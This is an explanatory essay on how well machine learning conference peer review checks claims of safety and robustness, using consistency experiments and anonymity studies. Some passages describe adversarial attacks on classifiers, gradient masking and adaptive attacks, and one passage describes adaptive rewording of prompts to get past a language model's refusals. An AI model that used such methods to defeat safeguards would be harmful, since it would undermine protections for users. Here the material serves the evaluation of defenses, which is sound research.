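# How reliably machine learning peer review evaluates claims of safety and robustness

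## How machine learning conferences review papers and what a robustness claim says

Machine learning is the part of computer science concerned with programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers publish mostly at annual conferences, while scientists in many other fields publish mostly in journals. The main general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has a program committee of reviewers and chairs who decide which papers to accept.

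Some of these papers claim that a method makes a model safer, for example that a classifier keeps working when someone tampers with its input, or that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. People outside the field rely on such claims and mostly cannot check them. The chairs of ICLR 2027 say that one reason to review papers is to communicate credibility to non-experts, who must make policy, business and personal decisions that research findings affect. How much these readers should trust an accepted paper's claim about safety or robustness depends first on what the committee does with the paper.

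### One submission, from upload to decision

Suppose three researchers submit a paper to NeurIPS about a method that they believe makes an image classifier hard to fool. The conference's handbook allows them nine pages of main text (NeurIPS, 2026). Proofs and experimental details can go in an appendix, which does not count toward the limit, and code can go in a separate file. They leave their names off everything because review is double-blind, which means that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names.

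The chairs can reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. The grounds have little to do with whether the paper's main claim is true. They include exceeding the page limit, shrinking the margins, leaving an author's name in the code, and submitting work that is under review elsewhere. ICLR (2026) reported that its chairs desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 valid submissions that year, some for citing publications that do not exist.

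Conferences then match papers to reviewers. *OpenReview NeurIPS 2021 Summary Report*, by McCallum, Bok and Beygelzimer, describes this step on OpenReview, the website that hosts the process. Software modeled each reviewer's expertise from the titles and abstracts of their earlier papers. An optimizer then combined the result with reviewers' bids for papers and their declared conflicts of interest. By 2025 the organizers trusted bids less, because of evidence that some people were colluding. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), relying more on the software probably introduced a different type of noise. Titles and abstracts can presumably identify someone who works on image classifiers, but it is less clear that they can identify someone who has tried to attack one.

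Three or four people then review the paper. In 2026, NeurIPS gave them about four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June. Each reviewer rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. NeurIPS defines quality to include whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses. Each reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

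Reviewers who choose 5 on the confidence scale declare that they carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Those who choose 3 or below declare that they did not, and those who choose 4 declare neither. ICML uses the same scale. Neither NeurIPS nor ICLR requires reviewers to read the appendix, and NeurIPS advises anyone who runs submitted code to use an isolated system, since nobody has vetted the code. A reviewer can therefore follow the rules and recommend the paper on the classifier without having looked at how the authors attacked it.

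Authors can answer their reviews in a rebuttal, a written reply submitted before the decision. In 2026 NeurIPS tried out an extra step before the rebuttal. The area chair, the senior committee member who reads a paper's reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection, writes a short first assessment listing the concerns that would decide the outcome. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* gives a possibly incorrect proof and a missing comparison as examples. Authors saw their reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to reply, in at most 10,000 characters per review. They could report new results but could not upload a revised paper. They then took part in a week of discussion, after which the reviewers and area chair discussed the paper alone for another week. Five days may be enough to run one more published attack on the classifier, but it is a short time to invent a new one.

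The other conferences have different rules. ICML limits the exchange to a rebuttal, a follow-up from the reviewer and a follow-up from the authors, each up to 5,000 characters. ICLR makes reviews public as soon as it releases them and lets authors revise the paper itself during the discussion, though reviewers may ignore changes that depart significantly from the original. Reviewers there can request additional experiments, but ICLR asks that these be limited in scope and strengthen results already in the paper.

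NeurIPS tells area chairs to weigh reviewers' comments more than their scores, and to discount their stated confidence, which "may be more a measure of personality". An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers has to write a justification as thorough as a full review. Senior area chairs then compare decisions across area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the whole process, make the final decisions. In 2025, area chairs sometimes found serious problems after the rebuttal that the reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected some highly rated papers as a result. When some authors asked why they could not respond, the program chairs said that letting everyone do so would add weeks to a fixed schedule.

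NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers that year, or 24.5%. ICLR's published rate for 2026 is similar, at 27.4%, but its denominator includes 5,042 withdrawn papers. ICLR accepted about 39% of the 13,763 papers that stayed until a decision.

### What a journal would do differently

Journals in the field, such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, accept papers on a rolling schedule (NeurIPS, 2026), so an editor can wait for a slow expert or send a paper back for more work and look at it again. Conferences review papers to a fixed deadline. ICML 2026 took papers until 28 January and planned to notify authors on 30 April. Its review process involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to Dudík (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. A social media post by Hiemstra (2026) puts submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, so the load may have grown a good deal since.

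If a paper needs more work than the rebuttal period allows, the committee rejects it and the authors usually try the next conference. The reviewers there are new, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews. The next committee may therefore never learn of an objection that the first thought fatal. Some venues are trying other processes. FAccT (2026), a much smaller conference on fairness, accountability and transparency with 985 submissions, introduced revise-and-resubmit this year and called it the year's biggest innovation.

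Conference reviewers used to be volunteers, but many are now required to review. For ICLR 2027, anyone who is an author on three or more papers must review at least six, unless they already serve as a chair. Every submission must also supply a registered reviewer if any of its authors qualifies, and one accepted paper at a recognized venue is enough to qualify. Reviewers who neglect the job can have their own papers rejected. ICML reserves the right to desk-reject all of them, and NeurIPS overturned decisions in 11 such cases in 2025. These penalties are aimed at late, empty or careless reviews, so a reviewer who is punctual and courteous but misses a false claim will probably not be penalized.

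Papers on protecting models also appear at security conferences, mainly the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX Security. The committee members at these conferences come from a field where breaking other people's systems is ordinary research.

### What the paper on the classifier claims

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. Often it is an ordinary picture with a change too small for a person to notice. A defense is a method that its authors say makes a model withstand attacks of a stated kind.

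Say the pictures are 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has three color values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may move every value up or down by at most 8. The authors test 1,000 pictures and report something like this (the figures are invented):

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack (each value changed by at most 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95% | 2% |
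| Classifier with the new defense | 90% | 54% |

The right-hand column shows robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The defended model labels 900 pictures correctly before the attack and 540 after it. The attack therefore succeeded on 360 of those 900 pictures, an attack success rate of 40%.

Ideally, a picture would count as safe only if the classifier gets every permitted version of it right. Write $x$ for the original picture, $y$ for its true label, $x'$ for an altered version and $f$ for the classifier. The quantity one would like to know is then

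$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x'\,:\,\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le 8}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\right]$$

The term in braces is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is its value for the worst version the attacker could have chosen, and the outer symbol averages that value over pictures. A picture this size has 3,072 color values, and most of them can take 17 settings within the limit, so the number of permitted versions has thousands of digits and nobody can try them all. The 54% in the table therefore depends on which attacks the authors ran, and a better attack would lower it.

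The limit of 8 is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, is allowed to change and is trying to achieve. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, such as "harmless" to get a malicious program past a filter. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, an old principle in cryptography. The defender may still keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

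Without a threat model, the claim would be either impossible or trivial to refute. The threat model sets fairly strict terms for both the defender and anyone trying to refute the claim. Someone who fools the classifier by changing color values by 20 has learned something useful about it but has not broken the defense, because the claim doesn't cover changes that large. Carlini and colleagues concede that the per-pixel limit is artificial and that real attackers have no reason to respect it. They argue for using it anyway because a model that fails even under this narrow condition will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

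The value of a robustness result depends heavily on how the authors attacked their own model. In a static attack, they run a well-known attack without changing its settings. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Many standard attacks follow the gradient, a calculation of which small change to each color value would push the classifier furthest toward a mistake. If a defense scrambles that calculation, an effect called gradient masking, the standard attack fails and the reported results look good, even though the pictures that fool the classifier still exist. An attacker who knows about the masking can estimate the gradient by sending the classifier many pictures and observing the labels, or can have the attack optimize a different quantity. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks alone to be "of very limited utility", since existing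 attacks were tuned against older defenses.

To test whether a language model refuses harmful requests, researchers collect such requests, let an attacker reword or add to them within stated rules, and report the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. A static test uses a fixed list of known trick prompts, while in an adaptive test the attacker first studies the defense and then writes new prompts to get around it.

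### Agreement and truth

Four reviewers on the committee read the paper on the classifier. They all find it clear, see that it tests the defense against several well-known attacks, and give it a 5. As an experiment, the conference sends the paper to a second committee, which also accepts it. The verdict has high reliability, the degree to which independent reviewers or committees reach the same verdict on the same paper. A month later, a doctoral student writes an attack for this particular defense that stays within the limit of 8 and brings robust accuracy down to 3%. So the verdict had low validity, the degree to which a verdict matches what is true of the paper, such as whether its claims are correct. The reviewers agreed because they had all looked at the same evidence, which did not include an attack designed for this defense.

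The two properties are not fully independent. If two committees disagree about whether a claim is correct, one of them is wrong, but opposite decisions on a paper may instead reflect disagreement about its significance. The ICLR chairs say that reviewers judge both correctness and significance. They call correctness "mostly objective", though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance entirely subjective. Two reviewers can both believe the 54% figure and still disagree about whether it matters. ICML reviewers rate soundness and significance separately, but each then makes a single overall recommendation. An acceptance or rejection alone therefore does not show whether the committee thought the claim was correct.

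For many papers, nobody ever learns whether the reviewers made the right decision. Robustness claims are unusual because an attack within the stated threat model either works or fails, and anyone with access to the model can try one. One successful attack can refute the claim, but a failed attack does not prove it, since a better one might succeed. Researchers have attacked many published defenses, and the results provide a check on reviewers that does not depend on other reviewers' opinions. This makes it possible to study separately whether committees agree with one another about a paper and whether the safety and robustness claims they accept are true.

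## How far reviewers and committees agree

The most direct way to learn whether committees agree is to have two of them review the same papers, as NeurIPS did in 2014 and 2021. ICLR has not done this, but it publishes its reviewers' scores, and several researchers have used them to estimate what a second committee would have decided.

### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the 2014 experiment, which they ran as program chairs. They picked 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions at random. They divided the reviewers into two groups at random, and the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered the conference's subjects. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee. Four papers dropped out, and the committees decided the other 166 as follows:

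| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 22 + 21 = 43 papers, or 25.9%. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The committees agreed on 74.1% of papers, and at their actual acceptance rates they would have agreed on 61.3% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33.

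Most of the agreement was on rejections. For someone who sees only accepted papers, a more useful measure is the retained share, the fraction of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and Committee 2 accepted 44, and 22 papers were accepted by both. Counting those 22 once for each committee gives 44 of 87 acceptances, a retained share of 50.6%. Random committees would have retained about 25%. The estimate is rough because there were so few papers, and Lawrence (2015), in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, puts the plausible range at 38% to 64%. He adds that area chairs knew which papers were duplicates and may have treated them slightly better.

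Before the results came out, Lawrence predicted that the committees would disagree on 20% of papers, Cortes predicted 25%, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%. The disagreement rate was about what people expected, but the result still caused a stir because it meant that rerunning the review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers, this time without telling the committees.

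| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Kappa, calculated from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Retained share | 44/87 (50.6%) | 198/401 (49.4%) |

The results are nearly identical, so growth does not seem to have made decisions less consistent, at least up to 2021. The retained share is easy to misquote because Beygelzimer and colleagues instead report the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected, which was 50.6%. Huang (2026) notes in *The Review Lottery* that 50.6% also happens to be the share that the committees retained in 2014. Huang also corrects the disagreement rate by excluding 118 of the 882 papers, which were counted as agreements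 although their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

The two committees agreed least on which papers were best. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks and some others for a lesser distinction called a spotlight. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for one or the other, with only 3 in common. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues noted in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, their first summary of the results, that each committee rejected more than half of the other's spotlights. An outsider who treats a spotlight as an especially strong endorsement is probably reading too much into it. Reviewers could also flag papers for an ethics review, for instance over privacy or security. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, with only 3 in common.

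Some of this disagreement is unavoidable in a selective conference, because papers vary continuously in merit and the cutoff usually falls where many of them are close together. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that if area chairs had also rejected every paper they marked as a weak acceptance, the acceptance rate would have fallen from 22.7% to 16.0%, and the retained share from 49.4% to 36.8%. Accepting more papers would have raised the retained share, but only by about as much as expected by chance.

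After the decisions, the organizers showed senior members of the committees the other side's reviews of disputed papers, and received comments on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, respondents considered the paper a borderline case on which the committees did not really disagree. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. NeurIPS had promised to accept any duplicated paper that either committee liked unless it had a fatal flaw, and it rejected four papers for that reason. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so a reader cannot assume that a paper recommended by all its reviewers would have been recommended by others.

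### Personal opinion and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence returned to the 2014 data seven years later to ask where the disagreement came from. They split each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$, $f_i$ is the part common to all the paper's reviewers, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Across about 6,000 scores, the variances of $f_i$, $b_j$ and $\epsilon_{ij}$ were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs had corrected for generosity, the common part made up 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or half, of the remaining variation, and personal opinion made up the rest. Some of that difference in opinion is expected, since a single score has to cover both rigor and novelty, which reviewers weigh differently.

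The estimate that half of the variation in scores is common to all reviewers may even be too high. If it were right, averaging three reviewers on each committee should cancel much of the personal opinion, and the two committees' mean scores should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. They actually correlated at 0.55. Some of the agreement within each committee therefore probably did not carry over to the other, possibly because reviewers on the same committee had discussed the paper with each other.

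The chairs also compared scores with later influence, which they measured as the logarithm of a paper's citations. They found no significant link among the 414 accepted papers (correlation 0.05, standard error 0.05). They could trace 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among these the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

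The correlation of 0.22 between accepted papers' quality scores and their citations is weak. Scores account for about 5% of the variation in citations, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Accepted papers all scored fairly well, though, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower any correlation. Reviewers' stated confidence predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their quality scores did, at 0.25, perhaps because both reviewers and later readers favor clear writing. Citations are a poor measure of correctness, particularly for safety claims, because a paper proposing a defense gains five citations when five groups publish papers that break it.

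### Estimates from ICLR's public scores

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, looked at the scores that ICLR reviewers give before rebuttal and discussion. In their model, each paper has a quality $s$, and each review is a reading of it with an error:

$$x=s+e$$

Quality, $s$, has a variance of 1 across papers, and the error has a variance of $v$ and is independent from one review to the next. Two reviews of the same paper share only $s$, so they correlate at $1/(1+v)$. For ICLR 2027, $v$ is estimated at 4.21, so two single reviews correlate at 1/5.21 = 0.19. Averaging three reviews divides the error variance by three, to 1.40, and two such averages correlate at 1/2.40 = 0.42. Reviewers have to pick one of four scores, which loses some detail and lowers the correlation between the recorded averages to 0.36.

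The study then simulated a conference for each year, accepting the 32% of papers with the highest mean score. This is about the share of reviewed papers that ICLR accepted in 2024 and 2025.

| ICLR | Reviewed papers | Correlation of two readings | Retained share | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 54% | 16% |
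| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47% | 25% |

Only the paper counts in this table were observed. The other columns come from a model of a conference that decides on first scores alone, whereas ICLR's area chairs decide after the rebuttal and can read the reviews. There is no record of which papers really belong in the top tenth.

The correlation fell because papers became harder to tell apart by score. Between 2023 and 2025, when ICLR kept the same scoring scale, the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. Reviewers of the same paper did not disagree more, and the variance among their scores fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. Scores of 8, a clear acceptance, went from 12.0% of the total to 7.8%, and by 2025 six scores in ten were a 5 or a 6, just below and just above the acceptance threshold. When papers are this close together, an ordinary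 difference of opinion is enough to decide which side of the threshold one falls on. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot say whether the submissions had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8.

Rejections of top papers jumped in 2027 for different reasons. ICLR reduced the number of possible scores from six to four, and papers had an average of only 3.1 reviews on 6 November, against 3.9 the year before. In a simulation, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 63.9% in 2026 to 58.5% in 2027. The new scale and the missing reviews account for 4.7 of those 5.4 percentage points. Much of the drop comes from ties, because 21% of the simulated papers have exactly the mean score at the cutoff and the simulation chooses among them at random. Area chairs presumably choose better than that, and more reviews may have arrived after 6 November, so the rise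 to 25% is less certain than the slower rise before it.

The number of reviewed papers grew by about 54% a year from 2023 to 2025 and by 115% in 2027. Hiemstra's figure of 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027 looks too high, since scored, withdrawn and desk-rejected papers add up to about 42,600. It may include registered papers that were never finished. Reviewers had written 125,048 reviews by early November. If each took three hours, as the authors assume, the first round took 188 working years, not counting discussion or the work of area chairs. At two hours each, it would be 125. Giving every paper as many reviews as in 2026 would take roughly another 50 working years and raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% by only about two points, to 60.8%. The authors, who are promoting their own design for the process, take this as a reason to redesign it.

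Huang applied a similar model to more than 36,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 but found no robust trend in how often a second committee would change the decision. Given the number of reviewers ICLR actually used, Huang estimated that this would happen for 20% to 25% of decided papers each year. With the number of reviewers held at two, estimated disagreement rises by 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of that rise disappears when withdrawn papers are included. Authors have become more likely to withdraw low-scoring papers, and the papers that remain are closer calls.

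Huang also tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, where the committees disagreed on 26.6% of decided papers. The model predicted 24.0% disagreement with three reviewers per paper and 21.9% with four, which was probably the usual number, so it seems to overstate how consistent committees are. The test is also fairly lenient, since a version of the model with much noisier reviewers would have passed it.

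The two papers are compatible because they use scores from different stages. Huang's are final scores, which reviewers may have changed after reading the rebuttal and each other's reviews. When Arbuzov and colleagues fit their own model to final scores, the correlation between two readings is 0.43 in both 2023 and 2025, matching Huang's estimates for those years. But the correlation for first scores fell from 0.27 to 0.22 over the same period, so first scores became less useful for telling papers apart. Huang's data also stop before the large growth of 2026 and 2027. The effect of the first-round decline on decisions depends on what reviewers do between their first and final scores.

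### Why scores converge after the rebuttal

Among ICLR 2025 papers that authors did not withdraw, reviewers raised 30% of scores and lowered 1.5%. Reviewers who started more than 2.5 points below the others raised their scores about half the time, while those who started at least that far above lowered theirs about one time in twenty. Over the review process, the correlation between two recorded scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33.

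*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) covers ICLR 2024 and 2025 and estimates that about 20% of accepted papers, mostly those near the borderline, benefited from higher scores after the rebuttal. Replies with precise answers and evidence were associated with higher scores, while vague or defensive replies had little effect. But the strongest predictors of a score change were the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores.

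Reviewers may change their scores because they have learned something, for example that they misread a table or that the authors have now run the missing experiment, or because they are giving way to the majority. The upward drift in scores does not show which explanation is right, because a rebuttal argues only for the paper, so an honest reviewer who changes their mind will usually do so in its favor. Replying does seem to matter. Arbuzov and colleagues cite figures from Louis and colleagues (2026), in which reviewers raised 27.0% of scores when the authors had replied and 2.7% when they had not. However, authors may be less likely to reply when they think a paper has no chance of acceptance.

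To isolate the effect of convergence, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who changed their scores as often as real ones did, but only in response to the initial scores. Agreement still rose from 0.15 to 0.26 for 2025, about three-fifths of the real increase. The share of accepted papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The number of places is fixed, so when a reviewer raises a paper's low score for no good reason, that paper may displace a better one. Reviewers can therefore come to agree more while choosing worse papers, though the simulation doesn't show that this happens at ICLR, because real reviewers get new information and the simulated ones got none.

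The 2021 NeurIPS experiment offers a better test, because its two committees discussed the same papers separately. If discussion had brought each committee closer to some fact about a paper, it should also have brought the committees closer to each other. But the correlation between their mean scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. Some authors put more effort into answering whichever committee seemed more favorable, and for 50 papers they replied only to that one. Uneven replies would tend to push the committees apart and could hide some real learning. Still, if rebuttals regularly settled what was true of a paper, the correlation would probably have risen more.

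Suppose one of four reviewers gives the paper on the image classifier a low score because its authors never tried an adaptive attack. On these figures, that reviewer is the most likely of the four to change the score. In 2025, about three in ten of the ICLR papers that authors did not withdraw had a single low score of this kind. ICLR accepted 53% of these papers when the reviewer raised the score and 19% when the reviewer did not. The records do not show whether the higher score led to the acceptance or followed from the way the discussion was already going. The scores also do not show whether the authors answered the objection or wore the reviewer down.

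An unresolved objection can still affect whether a paper is accepted. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) find that disagreement among ICLR reviewers lowers the chance of acceptance for high-scoring and borderline papers. It sometimes helps low-scoring papers, because it means that someone liked the paper.

### The same score in different topics

A score can also mean different things in different parts of the field, because each topic has its own partly separate group of reviewers. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared ICLR papers on different topics that had the same mean score, using 50,289 papers from 2021 to 2026. In its most striking result, ICLR accepted 52.6% of papers with a mean score of about 5 in the five most favored topics, but only 6.6% in the five least favored.

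As the paper says, that is an extreme, and it pools years in which a score of 5 gave different chances of acceptance. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at this score was 6.2 percentage points. Chance could explain much of this gap. If ICLR accepted 30% of such papers in every topic and each topic had 50 of them, the paper's minimum for a comparison, two topics would typically differ by about 6 points, and larger topics by less. In a test of all topics together, the topic helped predict the decision beyond the score and the year (p = 0.018), so the effect is probably real but modest for most pairs of topics.

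Unequal odds would not by themselves make the decisions wrong, because reviewers in one topic may be more generous, and area chairs who know this may be right to discount their scores. In 2026, ten fast-growing topics, such as reasoning with extra computing time, had an average acceptance rate of 32.5%, compared with 24.6% for ten stagnant topics, although their median scores were nearly the same. The gap could reflect fashion, or strengths that the scores did not capture.

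Xu and colleagues report no numbers for safety or robustness papers in their text or tables. They mention research on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, only as an example of work with its own criteria. It is therefore unclear whether a paper on a defense needs a higher or lower score than other papers to be accepted. Even if the scores were compared, they would not show how carefully reviewers had checked the paper's claim.

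### What reviewers have in common

All the ICLR estimates of how many good papers the conference rejects depend on a particular meaning of "good". Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' judgments have in common, including shared tastes, and say that a judgment every reviewer shares may still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point by imagining two committees that accept papers according to how many references they list. The committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would not be correct. Cortes and Lawrence also suggest that if committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper loses out every time.

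Both committees liked the paper on the classifier, so under the ICLR model it would probably count as high quality and its rejection as an error, even though the doctoral student's attack later broke the defense.

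## What anonymity changes in the verdict

Reviewers might agree about a paper because they all recognize the people who wrote it. To prevent this, most machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. They also hide reviewers' names from authors and the public, so that reviewers can criticize a paper without fear of retaliation. Some also hide reviewers' names from each other while they discuss a paper, so that a famous reviewer's reputation doesn't sway the rest. A conference can adopt any of these rules without the others.

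ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS all review double-blind, but they differ in what they reveal after the decision. ICLR publishes the full record of every submission, including the authors' names on rejected papers. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that NeurIPS releases only part of its records.

### Hiding authors from reviewers

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, used to show reviewers who had written each paper. Before deciding whether to change this, it ran an experiment on 500 papers, which Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*. They divided the reviewers at random into two halves. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see its authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. They then estimated what made a reviewer who could see the names give a favorable score:

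$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.83+0.80\,q+0.74\,c+0.49\,a+0.46\,u+\dots$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a favorable score, and $q$ is the paper's quality, in standard deviations, according to the two reviewers who could not see the authors' names. The variable $c$ is 1 if the paper has an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, $a$ is 1 if it has a famous author (someone with at least 100 papers and at least three at earlier WSDM conferences), and $u$ is 1 if it has an author at a top-50 university. These three variables are 0 otherwise. The remaining terms, such as gender and country, had no statistically significant effect.

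With all these terms at zero, a paper of average quality had about a 14% chance of a favorable score. An author at one of the four companies raised that to 25%. A top company multiplied the odds of a favorable score by 2.10, a famous author by 1.63 and a top university by 1.58. The company effect was equivalent to improving the paper's quality by 0.92 standard deviations. The two groups of reviewers gave about the same average scores, so seeing names did not make reviewers more generous overall. The experiment ended before the discussions and decisions, so it does not show how many more papers would have been accepted because reviewers saw the names.

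*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) raises a serious objection to the analysis. Suppose that papers from top companies really are better. $q$ captures only part of that difference, because two reviewers are a poor measure of quality. At WSDM, blind reviewers' ratings of the same paper correlated at only 0.38. Reviewers who see the names are judging the same better papers, so the part of the difference that $q$ misses appears in the model as an effect of the company. In simulations with no bias at all, a test designed to give false alarms at most 5% of the time could give them half the time or more. The paper argues that this test could have found bias at WSDM whether or not it existed, and does not claim that the reviewers were unbiased.

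A later experiment avoids most of this problem. In *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, Uchida (2025) took 657 submissions to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, and randomly assigned each to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Uchida compared the gap between top-20 institutions and the rest in the two sets of scores. Both sets covered the same papers, so differences in quality could not explain a change in the gap. Hiding the names shrank the gap by about 30%. The remaining 70% presumably reflects the content of the submissions, which suggests that prestige correlates with something reviewers value.

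Uchida also checked whether the names had helped reviewers choose well. Five years later, the papers blind reviewers would have selected had about as many citations as those chosen by reviewers who saw the names, and the data rule out an average difference of more than five citations. So seeing the names does not seem to have improved the selection. But Cosyne reviewers see only a two-page summary, and names may matter less to someone who has nine pages to read.

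The evidence from ICLR is weaker because the conference did not randomly assign papers to anonymous review. It showed reviewers the authors' names until 2017 and has hidden them since 2018. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) first found no change in the overall relationship between authors' citations and scores. They then divided the papers into thirds by authors' citations. Scores fell significantly for the most-cited third and did not change significantly for the others. Acceptances did not change significantly, probably because many of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted anyway. Reviewers also disagreed more once the names were hidden, as one would expect if they had been relying on the names as a shared cue.

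Manzoor and Shah (*Uncovering Latent Biases in Text*, 2020) studied the same change through the wording of the reviews. They trained a program to predict from a review which group of institutions the paper's authors came from, and adjusted for how easily it could predict this from the abstract. Comparing the years before and after the change, they found bias related to affiliation in both the text and the ratings, but none related to the authors' perceived gender.

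Area chairs may also favor well-known institutions. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) predicted ICLR's 2020 decisions from a paper's mean score and whether it came from a top-ten university. A top-ten affiliation had the same effect as an extra 0.15 points on the mean score, which would raise an even chance of acceptance to about 59%. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell accounted for most of the effect. Papers from Google and DeepMind got no detectable boost, although 26 of the 115 area chairs counted had an affiliation there, and papers from Microsoft did worse than others with the same scores. When Tran and colleagues also accounted for the last author's reputation, the university effect no longer met the usual standard of significance (p = 0.072), although they describe it as significant.

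Area chairs read the papers and the discussion, so they may see merits that the scores miss. If these merits are more common in papers from famous institutions, a fair area chair would accept those papers more often than others with the same scores. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) tried to distinguish this explanation from bias, using 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 with scores close to the cutoff. Papers without an author from a top-25 institution had acceptance rates 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points lower than others with the same scores in the two parts of the data. The gap was almost entirely among papers whose authors had also posted a preprint under their own names, though a stricter test could not distinguish the overall gap from chance.

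If area chairs had held outsiders to a higher standard, the outsiders' accepted papers should have been better than the insiders'. They received slightly fewer citations, so Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of a higher standard. But their method could have missed one, because prestigious institutions can attract citations for reasons other than quality. Area chairs may also have used the institution as a rough guide to quality, which double-blind review is supposed to prevent and this method could miss. In any case, a gap of a point or two is small compared with the disagreement between NeurIPS's paired committees.

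### Hiding reviewers from authors and the public

Anonymity lets reviewers tell a large lab candidly that its defense probably doesn't work, even if they may want a job there next year. It also means that a careless or hostile reviewer risks little damage to their reputation. In a survey reported in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), about 35% of respondents said they feared being identified if a conference published their reviews, while about 45% did not.

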